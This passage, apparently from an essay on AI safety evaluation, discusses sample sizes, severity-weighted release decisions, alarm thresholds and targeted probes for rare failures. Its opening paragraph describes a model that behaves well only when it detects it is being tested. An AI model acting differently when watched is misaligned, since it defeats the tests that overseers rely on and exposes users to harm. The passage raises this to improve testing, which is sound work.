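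If a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, more test data does not solve the problem. Thirty thousand clean responses may then share that single cause, so Kaur argues that they cannot be counted as independent evidence. Replaying real conversations reduces this problem. Monitoring a random sample of live responses avoids it, but only detects misbehavior after users have been exposed. Internal monitors might detect that a model is treating a situation as a test, but they do not measure how often it would misbehave outside one.

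### Severity and the sampling effort

One objection to counting occurrences is that the effort a behavior gets should depend on its severity rather than its frequency. A model that helps someone make a nerve agent once in ten million responses may be far more dangerous than one that insults a user once in a thousand. A team that divides its budget according to how often each behavior occurs would spend most of it on the insults.

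Kaur shows how to build severity into the calculation. Suppose the team initially considers the old and new rates in the example equally likely, and releasing the worse version would cost L times as much as an unnecessary delay. It should release the new version only if the evidence makes the old rate at least L times as likely as the new one. For a clean sample, this requires

n ≥ ln(L) / (0.0001 − 0.00001).

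If releasing the worse version is 100 times as harmful as a delay, the team needs about 51,000 clean responses. If it is 10,000 times as harmful, the team needs about 102,000. Making the harm 100 times as severe only doubles the sample in this case, while dividing both rates by 100 makes the sample 100 times as large.

Severe harm also justifies a more sensitive alarm. An alarm that goes off at the first harmful response has 80% power with about 16,000 responses, and a false-alarm rate of 15%. With a perfect grader, even a false alarm is triggered by a real harmful response, which is worth investigating when the harm is severe.

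The objection is therefore right about priorities, but a severe behavior is no easier to find in a random sample than an equally rare mild one. Williams and colleagues describe a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing it. Yet at ChatGPT's 2025 volume, a failure occurring once in ten million responses would happen about 250 times a day. For such behaviors, the team should put more effort into targeted probes and oversampling than into enlarging a random sample. OpenAI likewise considers traditional tests better than replay for rare but severe risks. The team still needs some random sampling, because it can write probes only for dangers it has thought of.
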